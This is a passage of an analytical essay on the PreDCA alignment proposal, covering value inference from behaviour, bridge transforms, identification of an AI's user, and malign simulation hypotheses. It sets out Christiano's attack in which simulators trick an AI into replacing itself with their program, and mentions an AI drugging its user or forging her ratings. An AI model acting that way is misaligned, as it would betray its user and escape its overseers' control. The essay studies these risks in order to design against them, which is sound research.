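All five produce the same behaviour. The perfect maximiser in the second row has a reward function that assigns 1 to the action Dana takes in each situation and 0 to every other action. The perfect minimiser has the negative of that function, and minimising the negative of a function is the same as maximising the function.

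The usual way to choose between explanations that fit equally well is Occam's razor, a preference for the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and goal together by the length of the shortest program that generates them, and show that this doesn't help. In the simplest pair that fits Dana, running the planner on the goal gives her policy. A short piece of extra code then turns the policy into the perfect maximiser, the perfect minimiser or the planner with no goal. If that code takes 100 bits, each of these three odd pairs is at most 100 bits longer than the simplest pair. The pair in which Dana wants to ruin her health is about as long as the sensible one, because it differs only by the two minus signs.

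This part of the argument is proved for any programming language that can express these few operations briefly. Someone could invent a language with a single symbol for the sensible pair, but nobody would have a reason to choose it without already knowing the answer. The further claim that the sensible pair is considerably more complex than the odd ones is only a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for it on the grounds that a sensible pair must contain all the information in the policy and also specify which parts are mistakes and how large they are. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of this bias would have to explain, for example, why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what counts as a mistake also differ between cultures, and people's reports of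 their own values can change with the order of the questions.

Even without the conjecture, simplicity does not distinguish a person's goal from its exact opposite. More data doesn't help, because the problem remains even for an observer who knows what Dana would do in every situation. Armstrong's essay *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* imagines a superintelligence that has all the world's video feeds and predicts human behaviour perfectly, yet still concludes that humans are fully rational. "It would not be wrong," he adds. In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* he compares this with two physical theories that make exactly the same predictions. A physicist can use either theory with no practical difference, but an AI that acts on Dana's goal will do very different things depending on whether it thinks she wants to be healthy or ill.

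### What g assumes about mistakes

PreDCA's rule has no separate term for a planner, only g and the length of the goal. Comparing the person with random policies rules out most of the odd explanations. If only one policy in a million does as well as Dana's at keeping her healthy, then almost every policy does at least as well as hers at ruining her health, so g for the goal of ruining her health is close to zero. Her policy is the worst possible one for the goal of avoiding whatever Dana does, so g for that goal is exactly zero, as it is for having no goal. The remaining odd explanation is that her goal is to do exactly what Dana does. This is the same brain-copying goal as before, and it scores around zero under a simplicity prior over policies.

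So g does escape the construction, because it rests on the assumption that people do better than chance at getting what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call an assumption like this normative, because no observation of behaviour could establish it. They hoped that a few minimal assumptions of this kind would let an AI infer the rest from data. The drawback of this one is that the formula has no planner, and so no term for mistakes. Under the rule, Dana's cigarettes can count either as a failure to reach her goal, which lowers g, or as part of the goal, which lengthens its description. Which of these scores better depends on the number of bits.

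Suppose that Dana faces 60 choices between two options, one of which is better for her health. In 40 of them, about food, sleep and exercise, she takes the healthy option. In the other 20, all after dinner, she smokes. Suppose also that all 2^60 ways of making these choices are equally likely policies, and that "stay healthy" takes 10 bits to state and each further clause takes 8. About one random policy in 150 makes at least 40 healthy choices, so g for "stay healthy" is only about 7. Only one policy exactly matches "stay healthy, but smoke after dinner", so g for that goal is 60. Under the rule, the second goal fits her behavior better even though it takes 8 more bits to state, so smoking counts as something she wants.

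This argument is too hasty, because PreDCA reads the person's program and not only a record of past choices. The program might also show that Dana would accept all 30 chances to get rid of her craving, such as a drug, a course or a friend's offer to hide the cigarettes. Someone happy to keep smoking would refuse them.

| Goal | K(U) | Score on 60 choices | Score on 90 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay healthy | 10 | −3 | 14 |
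| Stay healthy, but go on smoking after dinner | 18 | 42 | −8 |
| Stay healthy, smoke after dinner while the craving lasts, and take any chance to end it | 26 | 34 | 64 |

With the extra choices, "stay healthy" scores higher than the goal of a contented smoker. But the long third goal scores higher than both, because it matches everything Dana does and its extra clauses add little complexity. An AI acting on that goal would help her end the craving and keep handing her cigarettes in the meantime. Dana would say the cigarettes were lapses and that she never wanted them.

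A simplicity prior over policies would shrink these margins to a few bits, since a short program can produce all of this behaviour. But it gives no reason to expect the order to reverse. Policies that include the habit are rarer under such a prior, so adding the habit to the goal raises g by about as many bits as it lengthens the goal. Soto expects simplicity to strip out the mistakes, but this happens only where a mistake takes more bits to describe than it adds to g. Systematic mistakes are the least likely to meet this condition, and most of the biases that psychologists study are systematic.

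In her debate with Christiano, Kosoy suggested that mistakes could also be attributed to the agent's beliefs. Her example is a patient who must choose between a conventional pill and a homeopathic one and wants whichever works. The patient starts out 90 per cent sure that homeopathy works, then sees the result of a controlled experiment that favours conventional medicine. With no time to think, the patient doesn't connect the experiment with the choice and takes the homeopathic pill. With time to think, the patient may see the connection and take the conventional one. If the model allows for limited reasoning, the utility function that fits both cases is "take the pill that works", which favours the conventional pill even though the patient usually chooses the other.

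On this approach, how Dana's smoking is classified depends on what she would do after longer thought. If she smokes because she believes one more cigarette won't matter, and would stop once she had worked out the effect of a thousand such evenings, her smoking counts as an error of reasoning. If she would still smoke after working that out, it counts as something she wants. Many smokers would probably still smoke. Kosoy acknowledged that she had no complete argument that the model suits humans. She also recognised that looking for a utility function and a set of beliefs at the same time could lead to overfitting, since a strange enough set of beliefs can make almost any goal fit.

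### Choosing among the goals that remain

When Kosoy first described PreDCA, she noted that it doesn't require people to be perfect agents, since g can be finite. She suspected that a finite g makes the utility function "somewhat ambiguous", and that one could probably resolve the ambiguity arbitrarily, or perhaps by some risk-averse method. She added that fully specifying how to reconstruct a utility function, and checking that the result is reasonable, would take a lot more research.

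An arbitrary choice among the leading candidates does no harm if they agree about everything important, and Kosoy had earlier said she expected them to. Ideal methods of prediction depend on the choice of a programming language, but all the natural choices give similar predictions. She thought natural definitions of a person's values would likewise give similar utility functions. For Dana, though, the candidates disagree about whether the AI should hand her a cigarette tonight.

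A cautious AI could instead compare each action's worst result across the leading candidates and choose the action whose worst result is best. Suppose that giving Dana a cigarette is worth 0 if she only wants to be healthy and 10 if she wants to smoke, and that hiding the packet is worth 10 and 0. Offering her a nicotine patch and leaving the packet where it is might be worth 7 and 6. The cautious choice is the patch, and Dana may well agree. But the calculation needs a common scale for the two utility functions. Multiplying one of them by ten doesn't change how that function ranks the actions, but it can change which action is the cautious choice.

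A risk-averse method also needs a short list of candidate reward functions. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues about an agent that knows nothing about which reward function is right. Whatever policy the agent follows, there is some reward function under which it falls short of the best possible policy by at least half of the largest shortfall any policy could have. Risk aversion can therefore help PreDCA only after the inference rule has eliminated nearly all the candidates, in particular the opposites of the person's real goals.

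### Whether there is a right theory for reading values

Charlie Steiner, who has written a series of essays on learning human values, argues in *Goodhart* that it is a mistake to look for a person's true values. Humans, he says, are physical systems without a fixed set of preferences inside them, so anyone who infers their preferences has to choose a model of them first. For Dana, this means deciding which physical system counts as her, what to do when Thursday's choice contradicts Sunday's, and how to extend her preferences to situations she has never met. Steiner holds that there is no single privileged way of making these choices and that different ways can give very different results. He doesn't conclude that the task is hopeless, but thinks that choosing the model should itself involve learning how people want to be modelled. If Dana asks to have her evening cigarettes treated as lapses,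 then on his view that request should affect how an AI interprets her, whereas PreDCA keeps its formula fixed and treats the request as more behaviour to explain.

In one reply, John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, described a robot whose programmer gives it a utility function. The robot has no goals at the level of atoms, and a description of its circuits might suggest different goals from a description of its code. Yet the phrase "the utility function I programmed into the robot" refers to one definite thing. So having several levels of description doesn't by itself make values indefinite. But the robot's programmer has already settled which level matters, and nobody has done that for Dana.

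Kosoy thinks mathematics can settle the question. She believes that a simple mathematical theory of agency exists, as simple theories of probability and computational complexity do, and that it explains how agents can have goals about things they never observe. When another critic asked why anyone should take her candidate theory seriously, she cited its simplicity, the natural-seeming conditions it satisfies and the non-trivial theorems one can prove with it. She admitted that this explanation was not very legible, and invited the critic to name a theory that was at least as good.

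This is a reasonable way to choose between mathematical theories, and Steiner's argument doesn't rule out one model being much more natural than the rest. But Kosoy's own work so far contains several versions of the measure, which differ in whether the agent's beliefs are fixed and whether computing time counts. As the pill example suggests, a choice that would count as a wish if beliefs are fixed may be excused if they can vary. If the plausible versions gave the same answer in cases like Dana's, that would be good evidence for Kosoy's view.

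Experiments are also unlikely to catch an error. Another participant in the debate with Christiano pointed out that one can check predictions of someone's behaviour against what they do, but that nothing gives similar feedback on claims about their values. Kosoy agreed that testing was very hard. She suggested using a very powerful mathematical program to work out how the inferred utility function ranks a few simple, fully specified scenarios. People could then compare those rankings with their own judgement. This would leave complicated scenarios untested, and in one of those an AI could satisfy the function in an unwanted way.

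### Wanting something not to happen

Dana's craving raises a separate problem, which comes from IBP and would remain even if the inference rule were perfect. In IBP, values concern which computations the world runs. Dana wants the world not to run the computation that amounts to her craving a cigarette, but the original theory cannot represent this wish.

The reason is that the bridge transform can never rule out that a program is running. Suppose an AI can give Dana a drug that ends her craving. The AI assigns a loss of 10 if the craving runs and 0 if it doesn't. Without the drug, her behaviour depends on the craving, so the craving certainly runs and the loss is 10. With the drug, nothing physical depends on the craving any more, so under the transform it may or may not run. The AI prepares for the worst case, so it again counts a loss of 10 and has no reason to give her the drug.

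Kosoy and Appel therefore imposed the monotonicity requirement, under which an agent can never count additional computations in the world as a loss. Kosoy illustrated it with an agent that cares only about the experiences of being in a red room and being in a green room. The agent may prefer green to red, but it must rank having neither experience as worst, or tied for worst, and having both as best, or tied for best. In Dana's case, an AI could prefer a calm evening to an evening of craving, and might give her the drug for that reason. But it would still have to regard the craving as at least as good as no experience at all.

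Kosoy wrote that for an agent whose values fit the formula, nothing can be worse than the destruction of the universe, and adding another world, cut off from this one, can never make things worse, whatever happens there. If the agent is selfish, death is the worst thing that can happen to it. But most people would rather a world of pure suffering did not exist, and some would choose death over certain kinds of pain. When a reader asked how the theory could then model humans, Kosoy's short answer was that she didn't know. About a year after publishing IBP, she called the apparent conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory, and wrote that every solution she knew required "biting a strange philosophical bullet".

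In 2025 Marcus Ogren published new definitions that remove the requirement. He calls the original operation the liberal bridge transform and adds a conservative one. The liberal version accepts every belief about running programs that is compatible with the physical hypothesis, including the belief that everything is running. The conservative version starts from the accepted beliefs that leave as many outputs open as possible, then adds only what is needed to make the result a valid hypothesis. In the robot example, the conservative transform leaves open the output of Q, the program that has no effect on the turn, so Q doesn't run. In the drug example, Dana's craving is in the same position as Q. The AI now calculates a loss of 0 if it gives her the drug and 10 if it doesn't, so it gives her the drug.

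Ogren proves that the conservative transform always yields a consistent hypothesis about computations, and that applying it to such a hypothesis leaves it unchanged. The drawback is that, unlike with the original transform, the AI can conclude that a program isn't running and later have to withdraw that conclusion, as it would if it found the scratch that depends on Q.

An AI that wants some computations not to run also has a reason to be careful about its own calculations. It could find out exactly how bad Dana's craving would be by simulating her brain in detail, but in IBP the simulation would itself be a run of the craving. Ogren explains that a physicalist agent can avoid this by using rougher methods that narrow down the answer without carrying out the whole computation. The new definitions let PreDCA's inference rule include "no craving" among Dana's possible goals, but they don't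 change how the rule scores her cigarettes.

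## Finding the AI's precursors and picking out the user

PreDCA's inference rule works on any program, so the AI has to identify Dana as its user before it can act on Dana's values. A hypothesis about the whole world describes billions of people, along with their pets, machines and perhaps some aliens. Kosoy proposes narrowing down these candidates in two stages. The AI first looks for its precursors, the agents that could have prevented it from existing by acting differently, and then picks out the user among them.

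### Who could have prevented the AI from existing

Let G be the AI's program and H another agent that exists according to the hypothesis Θ. Under Kosoy's 2022 definition, H is a precursor of G if H has some policy σ such that, under Θ, G's source code would not run if H followed σ. She left some details for later, such as how to handle an H that exists only with a certain probability.

Suppose Ruth starts an AI at noon by pressing a button, and Θ describes the room and the wiring but leaves open whether she presses it. To test whether she is a precursor, the AI keeps only the members of Θ in which she doesn't press the button and applies the bridge transform to them. Nothing physical in these members depends on the outputs of the AI's program G, so G no longer has to run, and Ruth is a precursor. "Does not run" has to mean only that G doesn't have to run, because the original bridge transform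 can never establish that a program isn't running.

Ruth's cat is a precursor too, because it could have chewed through the power cable at five to twelve. The cat has never taken any interest in cables, but a single policy that would have stopped the AI is enough. Distant aliens qualify if they could have invaded Earth long ago. Aliens 100 light-years away would have had to set out more than a century before noon, so a civilisation there that is only 50 years old is not a precursor. The table under the computer is not a precursor either, even though it could have collapsed, because it isn't an agent.

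Because the definition allows any policy, it also covers cases where someone else would have stepped in. Suppose Ruth's colleague Omar would have pressed the button if she had refused. Her refusal alone would then have changed nothing, but either of them could have smashed the computer, so both are precursors.

Agents that exist only because of what the AI does are not precursors. Suppose the AI could build a robot that enjoys everything equally and would be very easy to please. While the AI looks for precursors, it treats its own future choices as open, so Θ doesn't determine whether the robot will exist. The bridge transform therefore doesn't imply that the robot's program runs. Kosoy kept the precursor test after adding other ways of finding the user, because otherwise the AI could create a new agent and make it the nominal user.

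### When the hypothesis already says what happened

The test worked on Ruth because Θ didn't imply whether she would press the button. A more complete hypothesis might describe her brain and her morning in enough detail to imply that she presses it. Adding "Ruth doesn't press" would then contradict that hypothesis and leave only the zero measure, so the test would give no answer for Ruth, even though she created the AI.

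A reader asked Kosoy how this could be, since the creation would obviously not have happened if the creator had acted differently. She replied that the usual counterfactuals of infra-Bayesianism, which she calls hard counterfactuals, make sense only if the hypothesis has Knightian uncertainty about the supposed event. An agent can safely assume such uncertainty about its own future actions, but not about everything other agents do.

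She thought the flaw might be harmless. A hypothesis that specifies Ruth's decision may need such a long description that a simplicity prior gives it hardly any weight. A hypothesis that leaves her decision open whatever the AI would do, like the one in the example above, may also have little effect. The AI prepares for the worst case. If the worst case is that Ruth never presses the button, nothing the AI could choose would improve it, so the hypothesis has no influence on the AI's decisions.

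That leaves hypotheses in which Ruth's decision depends on how the AI would behave. She may have studied the design and pressed the button because she predicted that the AI would help her. Her choice then varies with the AI's policy, which Θ leaves open, and the test works. Kosoy says infra-Bayesianism can already handle such cases. They resemble Newcomb's problem, in which someone fills a box according to a prediction of what you will choose. The cat made no such prediction, so this argument can't show that the test works for the cat, but that may not matter as long as the test finds Ruth.

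Kosoy also suggested that the test use coarsenings of Θ, which are looser hypotheses that allow everything Θ allows and more, instead of Θ alone. She constructs these "soft counterfactuals" by taking all the coarsenings of Θ in the simplicity prior, adding the supposition about H to that mixture, and rescaling the result so that its total weight is 1.

Suppose, for example, that Θ takes 30 bits to state. Under Θ, the AI runs if and only if someone presses the button, and Ruth presses it. One coarsening drops the clause about Ruth and takes 25 bits. In another, the AI would have started even if nobody had touched the button, and this exception to the ordinary wiring brings it to 35 bits. Once we suppose that Ruth doesn't press the button, Θ itself contributes nothing. The two coarsenings have prior weights of 2^−25 and 2^−35, so the one in which the AI fails to run has 1,024 times the weight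 of the other, which makes Ruth a precursor.

But Θ has many coarsenings, and the loosest allows anything to happen. It has a large weight because it is very short, and it leaves open whether the AI exists, no matter whom the AI is testing. A hermit on a remote island who couldn't reach the computer would then look like a precursor. To avoid this, the test would have to discount very vague hypotheses or require more than a bare possibility that the AI doesn't run.

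Kosoy's other repair makes no suppositions about policies and instead applies the bridge transform twice. The first application gives the usual belief about triples (y, α, x), where α records which outputs the physical facts leave open. One then chooses the programs of interest, here just G, and keeps only the information in α and x about whether the world determines G's outputs. The second application uses this information in place of the physical state, and its result should show which programs affect whether G runs. If one chooses all programs instead of only G, the second application returns every program that is running, which Kosoy thought made sense.

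In Ruth's case, pressing the button settles G's outputs, which would otherwise stay open, so her program ought to appear among the causes. The original bridge transform may leave her program out, because it allows G to be running even when nobody presses the button, so her choice can look irrelevant. Ogren's conservative transform may suit the construction better.

Transforming twice also doesn't fix the original flaw. If Θ already fixes Ruth's choice, there is no alternative output to compare, and her program counts as a cause of everything, just as 2 + 2 counted as running everywhere. The same would be true of the hermit's program if Θ fixed his choices. Kosoy wasn't sure which of two natural ways of restricting α to the chosen programs is correct. Her list of main concerns about PreDCA began with possible "major conceptual holes" in the definition of precursors.

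### Recognising a human being

Even a perfect test would produce a long list of precursors, including Ruth, Omar, the cat, much of the world's population and Ruth's great-grandmother, who could have decided not to have children. Kosoy notes that without further selection the AI might assist every human who ever lived, and perhaps some earlier hominids.

In her first outline, the AI uses a rough classifier to label each agent on the list benign, irrelevant or malign. Humans are benign, the cat is irrelevant, and malign agents are those whose presence suggests that the whole hypothesis is a trap. The classifier would use the agency score g, the computing resources an agent seems to have, a very rough model of humans based on neuroscience, and whatever people know about other AIs. The agency score would separate Ruth from a thermostat, but a high score wouldn't be enough to identify her, because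 an alien or a machine might score higher than any human.

Kosoy said she had no concrete plan for building a good enough classifier, since it would need contributions from outside computer science. Soto doubted that a model of human cognition would help much, because it could describe only the computational side of being human. Describing bodies as well would require a way to recognise a body in any hypothesis, and each hypothesis describes the physical world in its own terms. Later in 2022, in reply to his criticisms, Kosoy wrote that she no longer believed a model of human cognitive science was necessary.

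The AI also has to find the right program for Ruth. Infinitely many programs would have produced everything she has done so far, but they differ in what they would do next. According to *PreDCA*, the AI should choose the most agent-like of them, the one with the highest g − K(U).

It is also unclear where the boundary between Ruth and her environment lies. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* asks whether a person's inputs are the light on the retina or the voltages at the surface of the brain, or perhaps only of the cortex, and whether an inner monologue counts as input or output. Similarly, if Ruth has a sensor strapped to her arm, the AI might treat the sensor's signals, rather than her muscle movements, as her actions. Kosoy hopes that the bridge transform and a measure of agency will together settle these questions, but she says she doesn't know how this would turn out for humans.

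Soto raised a more basic doubt about whether the bridge transform finds the right programs. For example, one program might search for a contradiction in a mathematical theory while another searches for a proof that there is none. If one succeeds, the other must fail, so changing one program's output means changing the other's. If the world runs either program, the transform can therefore count both as running. Soto concluded that the transform detects which outputs the world has information about, which is not quite the same as detecting which programs the world runs.

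A design that has to find a human being could therefore find people who aren't there. Soto imagined a program that simulates a person in a room with a computer. The computer gives her an electric shock if it finds a contradiction in the theory, and the program reports only whether she screamed. An ordinary search for contradictions, with no person in it, gives the same yes-or-no answer. Kosoy replied that a room with a person in it has many outputs besides the scream, namely everything the person does from beginning to end. The ordinary search doesn't determine these other outputs, so the transform doesn't assert that a person exists. Soto accepted this reply, and it is a good answer for human beings, whose behaviour contains far more information than a single bit.

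### Closeness in cause and effect

Kosoy proposed picking out the user among the humans by measuring how closely each agent interacts with the AI. To test whether one agent affects another, one considers a counterfactual in which the first agent takes a random action, and calculates the mutual information between that action and what the second observes, which is the number of bits that one reveals about the other.

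Suppose the AI prints a random 0 or 1, each with a probability of one half. Ruth reads it without error, so her observation shares 1 bit with the AI's action, which is the maximum. Omar is looking from across the room and misreads the digit a quarter of the time. For an observer who misreads with probability e, the mutual information is

I = 1 + e log₂ e + (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

For Omar, this comes to 1 − 0.5 − 0.31, or about 0.19 bits. Someone in another building who can only guess is wrong half the time and shares no information with the AI.

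The action has to be random because two agents can behave alike without affecting each other. If the AI and a stranger both respond to the same news broadcast, what the AI prints may match what the stranger sees on television. Once a coin flip decides what the AI prints, it no longer matches what the stranger sees, but Ruth still reads whatever appears on the screen.

Kosoy uses this measure to construct causal cones, which resemble the light cones of physics. The future cone of the AI's origin contains the points on other agents' timelines at which they can observe something the AI has done. The past cone of a later time t contains the points from which other agents' actions can still reach the AI's sensors by t. An agent's timeline passes through the overlap of the two cones if the agent can notice something the AI did and then do something that the AI notices by t.

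Suppose that Ruth sees each character almost at once and a camera records her reaction, all within a second of noon. She then meets the overlap when t is one second. A manager who receives an hourly summary and phones in her comments meets it when t is about an hour. The aliens 100 light-years away can't meet it until t is at least 200 years, and Ruth's great-grandmother, who died long ago, never meets it. To a first approximation, Kosoy takes the user to be the precursor who meets the overlap at the smallest t.

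The two directions carry different amounts of information. Ruth can see every character the AI prints, but no camera records every nerve signal that leaves her brain. If 1,000 random bits left her brain and the camera recovered 20 of them, the AI's observations would share only 20 bits with her actions. Kosoy therefore suggested fixing t at a value by which only the user should have met the overlap condition, and choosing the agent who meets it at the highest threshold of mutual information.

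Later in 2022 she described a different rule, which uses a cut-off instead of comparing agents. Any agent whose loop with the AI is tight enough counts as a user, and the AI discards any hypothesis that contains no user or more than one. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* uses the same rule to discard hypotheses in PSI. Its example is an AI that is switched on in a room with its user, so that early in its history it has a short, tight loop with the user and with nobody else.

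If the cat is sitting on the desk, light from the screen reaches its eyes as soon as it reaches Ruth's. Mutual information depends on what an observer receives, whether or not the observer understands it, so the cat might share almost as much information with the AI as Ruth does. The AI would then have to use the agency score to tell them apart. A footnote in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* warns that the designers must set the agency threshold correctly and make sure there are no other agents in the room, or risk an AI version of *The Fly*, in which a teleportation machine merges a scientist with an insect.

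### Fixing the user before the AI starts

The loop between Ruth and the AI exists only after noon, but the AI uses it only to identify her. It acts on the values she had before it could influence her. *PreDCA* describes the user as an "instant-agent" that precedes the AI's existence. In PSI, the AI identifies the user by analysing cause and effect. It uses the same analysis to find the point on her timeline when it begins to affect her, and takes only the part before that point as its model.

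Suppose an AI tries to satisfy whatever Ruth wants at the moment. It could spend the day on her projects, which she would rate at 60, or give her a drug that makes her rate everything at 100, so it gives her the drug. An AI whose target is Ruth's utility function just before noon uses that function to judge both options. If that function assigns −50 to a drugged life, the AI works on her projects instead.

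The same reasoning applies to the reward channel. Ruth's instructions, ratings and complaints after noon are only evidence about a utility function that is already fixed. Forging her ratings would not change that function, and would leave the AI knowing less about it.

The protection covers only influence that comes after the starting point. Ruth may have spent months talking to earlier versions of the AI, and they may have changed what she wants. If those versions were different programs from G, on a literal reading their influence is part of Ruth's past, and G takes the altered values as hers. To prevent this, the builders would have to treat the whole series as one AI and place the starting point before the first version.

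### Whether a fixed target freezes people's values

If the AI can't change its target, Ruth can't either. If she realises ten years later that she was wrong about something important, the AI will still act on the values she had when she pressed the button. People who worry about this on a larger scale often point out that if the Romans had locked in their morals 2,000 years ago, we might still have slavery. Someone who believes in moral progress has no reason to think that it is now complete.

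Kosoy doesn't think lock-in is a meaningful concern. As Soto understood her position, the AI should serve the preferences people have now, and these may well include the long-term flourishing of humanity. Someone horrified by the Roman example already wants a future that can improve on the present, so an AI acting on that person's utility function has a reason to allow it. Soto pointed out that most effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, would probably disagree, because they value humanity's potential apart from anyone's current preferences. Kosoy agreed that they would, and said she thought most of them were confused about ethics.

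Soto accepted part of this view. He expected the user's utility function to favour leaving many decisions to future people, so PreDCA would not lock in anything naively narrow. But he thought PreDCA would still leave "an indelible fingerprint on the future". People's biases are numerous and systematic, and even a very good theory might not distinguish what people would agree on from the quirks of their civilisation. Some of those quirks could have awful consequences if an AI acted on them permanently.

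Kosoy's reply works for a user who wants to be able to change her mind. If Ruth cares about what she would conclude with more thought and experience, then the AI serves the younger Ruth partly by listening to the older one, as long as it hasn't manipulated her in between. The reply doesn't help with a user who doesn't want to be able to change his mind. A Roman senator who wanted slavery to last forever would get what he wanted, unless his wish depended on a false belief about slaves and the AI's way of inferring values allowed for mistaken beliefs.

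The reply also assumes that the AI has read the utility function correctly. In Dana's case, the inference rule could count her evening cigarettes as something she wants. Fixing the target in the past would make such an error hard to undo. If the AI already knew her program, her later protests would not change its conclusion, because it would have foreseen them when it reached that conclusion.

### Teams, owners and earlier AIs

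Suppose Ruth and her four co-workers are standing around the screen at noon. Each is a precursor, reads the AI's output without error, and reacts within a second. In Kosoy's first outline, the AI would follow some combination of the human precursors' utility functions. Under the later rule, it would find five users and discard the hypothesis even though it is true, leaving it with only false hypotheses to act on.

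The builders could avoid this by leaving one person alone with the AI when it starts, but the other four would then have to rely on that person's goodwill. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* assumes a single user for simplicity and leaves the extension to groups to the reader. In a footnote, Kosoy speculates that this extension may be unnecessary because the AI might arrange cooperation among all the agents who could have affected its creation.

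An owner who doesn't operate the AI is less likely to be picked as its user. Suppose Ruth is a technician who operates the AI, and Vera owns the company and reads a report on the AI every Friday. Vera is a precursor, since she could have cancelled the project. But she meets the overlap of the causal cones only after several days, and her report leaves out most of what the AI prints. The AI therefore acts on Ruth's values, and Vera's wishes count only as far as Ruth cares about them. If Vera wants the AI to act on her own values, she has to operate it herself.

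An intruder who locks Ruth out at five to twelve and presses the button would become the user in the same way. Kosoy's definition relies on physical and computational relations, not on ownership or permission, so the design needs a guarded door to keep intruders out.

The last case is an earlier AI that wrote G's code. It is a precursor because it could have written a different program. Kosoy treats programs that always give the same outputs as equivalent, so renaming a few variables would not have counted as a difference, but changing one important constant might have. Under her first outline, a hypothesis isn't suspect merely because previously created AIs are among the precursors, and the classifier should label them irrelevant. It couldn't do that from the agency score alone, because a capable AI might well score higher than Ruth, so it would need to use what people know about how the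 earlier system was built.

If the builders shut the earlier AI down before noon, the closeness test also excludes it, because it never observes anything that G does. But they may prefer to keep it running as a monitor. It would then read without error every character G prints and respond within milliseconds, long before Ruth. If G takes the user to be the agent with the smallest t, it would act on the monitor's goals. If G uses the cut-off instead, it would find two users and throw away the true hypothesis. Unless the agency score or the classifier reliably excludes the monitor, the builders would have to keep it away from G's output until G has identified Ruth.

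## Simulation hypotheses and the claim to solve inner alignment

The AI looks for its user separately in each hypothesis it holds. If it gives most weight to a false hypothesis, it can apply every definition correctly and still serve the wrong agent, or serve Ruth while acting on false beliefs. Kosoy designed part of PreDCA to deal with what she calls malign simulation hypotheses, false hypotheses in which the AI is running in a simulation controlled by someone who wants to steer its actions.

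### How a simulation can come out simpler than the world

Paul Christiano described the threat in a 2016 essay about the universal prior, another name for the Solomonoff prior. This prior considers every program that could have produced the AI's observations, and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. Some short programs simulate whole universes. Conway's Game of Life, for example, produces very complicated patterns by applying a few simple rules to a grid of cells. According to *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Mark Xu's write-up of the argument, agents with preferences would quite likely appear in some of these universes. If they work out that somebody elsewhere bases important decisions on the prior, they have a reason to influence it. They can do this by reproducing the data that person's AI has received, then adding a continuation of their own choice.

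A Cartesian AI has to compare this hypothesis with the ordinary one. Each needs some laws of physics, plus bridge rules that say where in the resulting universe to find the AI's observations. These rules are long in the ordinary world, but the simulators can put their data somewhere easy to describe, such as their equivalent of the spins of electrons. The numbers of bits in this table are invented:

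| | Ordinary world | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Laws of physics | 40 | 45 |
| Where to find the AI's observations | 60 | 35 |
| Total for a Cartesian AI | 100 | 80 |
| Total for a physicalist AI | 40 | 45 |

For the Cartesian AI, the simulation hypothesis is 20 bits shorter and therefore about a million (2^20) times as probable. Kosoy gave Filan an example in which it is 100 bits shorter, which would make the AI practically certain it was in a simulation. More observations don't help as long as the simulators copy what really happens, because both hypotheses then predict the same pixels.

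The danger comes when they stop copying reality. Suppose the simulation matches reality until three o'clock. After that, something wonderful happens in it if the AI has replaced itself with a program the simulators designed, and something horrible happens if it hasn't. Ruth's AI believes this and replaces itself just before three. A minute later it would have seen that the prediction was false, but by then the other program is in charge. Kosoy described this attack to Filan, who added a version in which disaster follows if the AI ever departs from a certain policy. An AI that sticks to the policy never finds out whether the threat was real. Kosoy thought that an AI that only makes forecasts would be vulnerable too, because the simulators could choose forecasts that lead people to do something irreversible.

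An AI that still has to find out what its values are is open to a more direct attack. In an early reply to Christiano, one participant imagined simulators who convince the AI that the being in front of it only looks human and really wants what the simulators want. An AI that already knew its utility function could largely ignore simulation hypotheses as long as its choices mattered much less inside a simulation than outside. But an AI that infers its utility function from the world can't compare the stakes until it knows whose utility function to use. Another participant suggested that the AI could behave as if it were outside any simulation, but then accepted that the designers would need a formal definition of a simulation hypothesis, which is hard to give.

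### Whether simulators could reach the AI

Kosoy acknowledged to Filan that the argument sounds absurd at first, but said she found it more convincing the more she thought about it. Critics have mostly asked whether the simulators could do what the argument requires.

In the discussion of *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like*, Christiano retold his argument as the story of a civilisation that discovers that its physics is a tiny Turing machine, a very simple abstract computer. Its members suspect that they exist only because somebody is using a universal prior, and they spend a small part of their resources on influencing that person. To do so, they would first have to know where in their universe to write. They can study the machine's rules from within, but not the rule that determines which of its events count as output.

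A critic in the same discussion considered a machine with 80 output instructions, each of which might write a 0, write a 1 or do nothing. This gives 3^80 possible output rules, or about 127 bits of uncertainty, which no amount of intelligence can reduce because nothing inside the machine depends on which rule is in use. Christiano replied that a hypothesis about an ordinary camera has the same difficulty, since it also needs an output rule that happens to pick out that camera. The civilisation can send its message through many channels at once, such as the highest-energy events it can produce and clumps of matter the size of stars, and it only has to do better than a camera whose builders weren't trying to be noticed. Christiano conceded that the civilisation comes later in history and lives in a busier universe, which makes its signals harder to single out, but he expected this to be a small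 disadvantage.

The critic also objected that Christiano repeatedly assumed the simulators would do things a sensible agent wouldn't, and added only a few bits to the description for each assumption. For example, a 1 per cent probability that they attempt the project adds about 7 bits. Enough of these additions would cancel a 20-bit advantage. Nobody has added up the bits for either side, so the exchange doesn't settle which hypothesis is shorter.

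Computing power is a further obstacle. No program can compute the universal prior exactly, so *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* asks how beings inside one of its programs could work out who is using the prior and what those users will conclude. A reader replied in the same discussion that algorithms for the same task usually differ enormously in efficiency. The simulators could therefore have a more efficient method of prediction than the AI, which they need in order to fool it. The reply seems right for an AI with limited computing power, which is the only kind anyone could build.

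*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* describes a different doubt, which its author has since partly given up. If the best available method of reasoning concludes that the AI is probably in a simulation, perhaps we should believe it too, in which case the conclusion isn't the result of an attack. Kosoy's answer is that the AI and a person beside it see much the same evidence, but only the AI has to reach this conclusion. Simulators who want power have a reason to simulate an AI that is about to become powerful, but no reason to simulate the life of a passer-by. So the AI can explain its observations by supposing that someone wanted to deceive it. If it assumes it is in the ordinary world, it has to accept as a brute fact that it is this machine and not some clump of dust in outer space, and a Cartesian prior penalizes that hypothesis by the many bits needed to specify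 the fact.

### What physicalism removes

A physicalist AI finds itself by looking for its own program, so it needs no bridge rules and the second row of the table no longer applies. The ordinary world now takes 40 bits and the simulation 45, which makes the ordinary world 32 times as probable. The simulators no longer gain anything by writing their data somewhere easy to describe.

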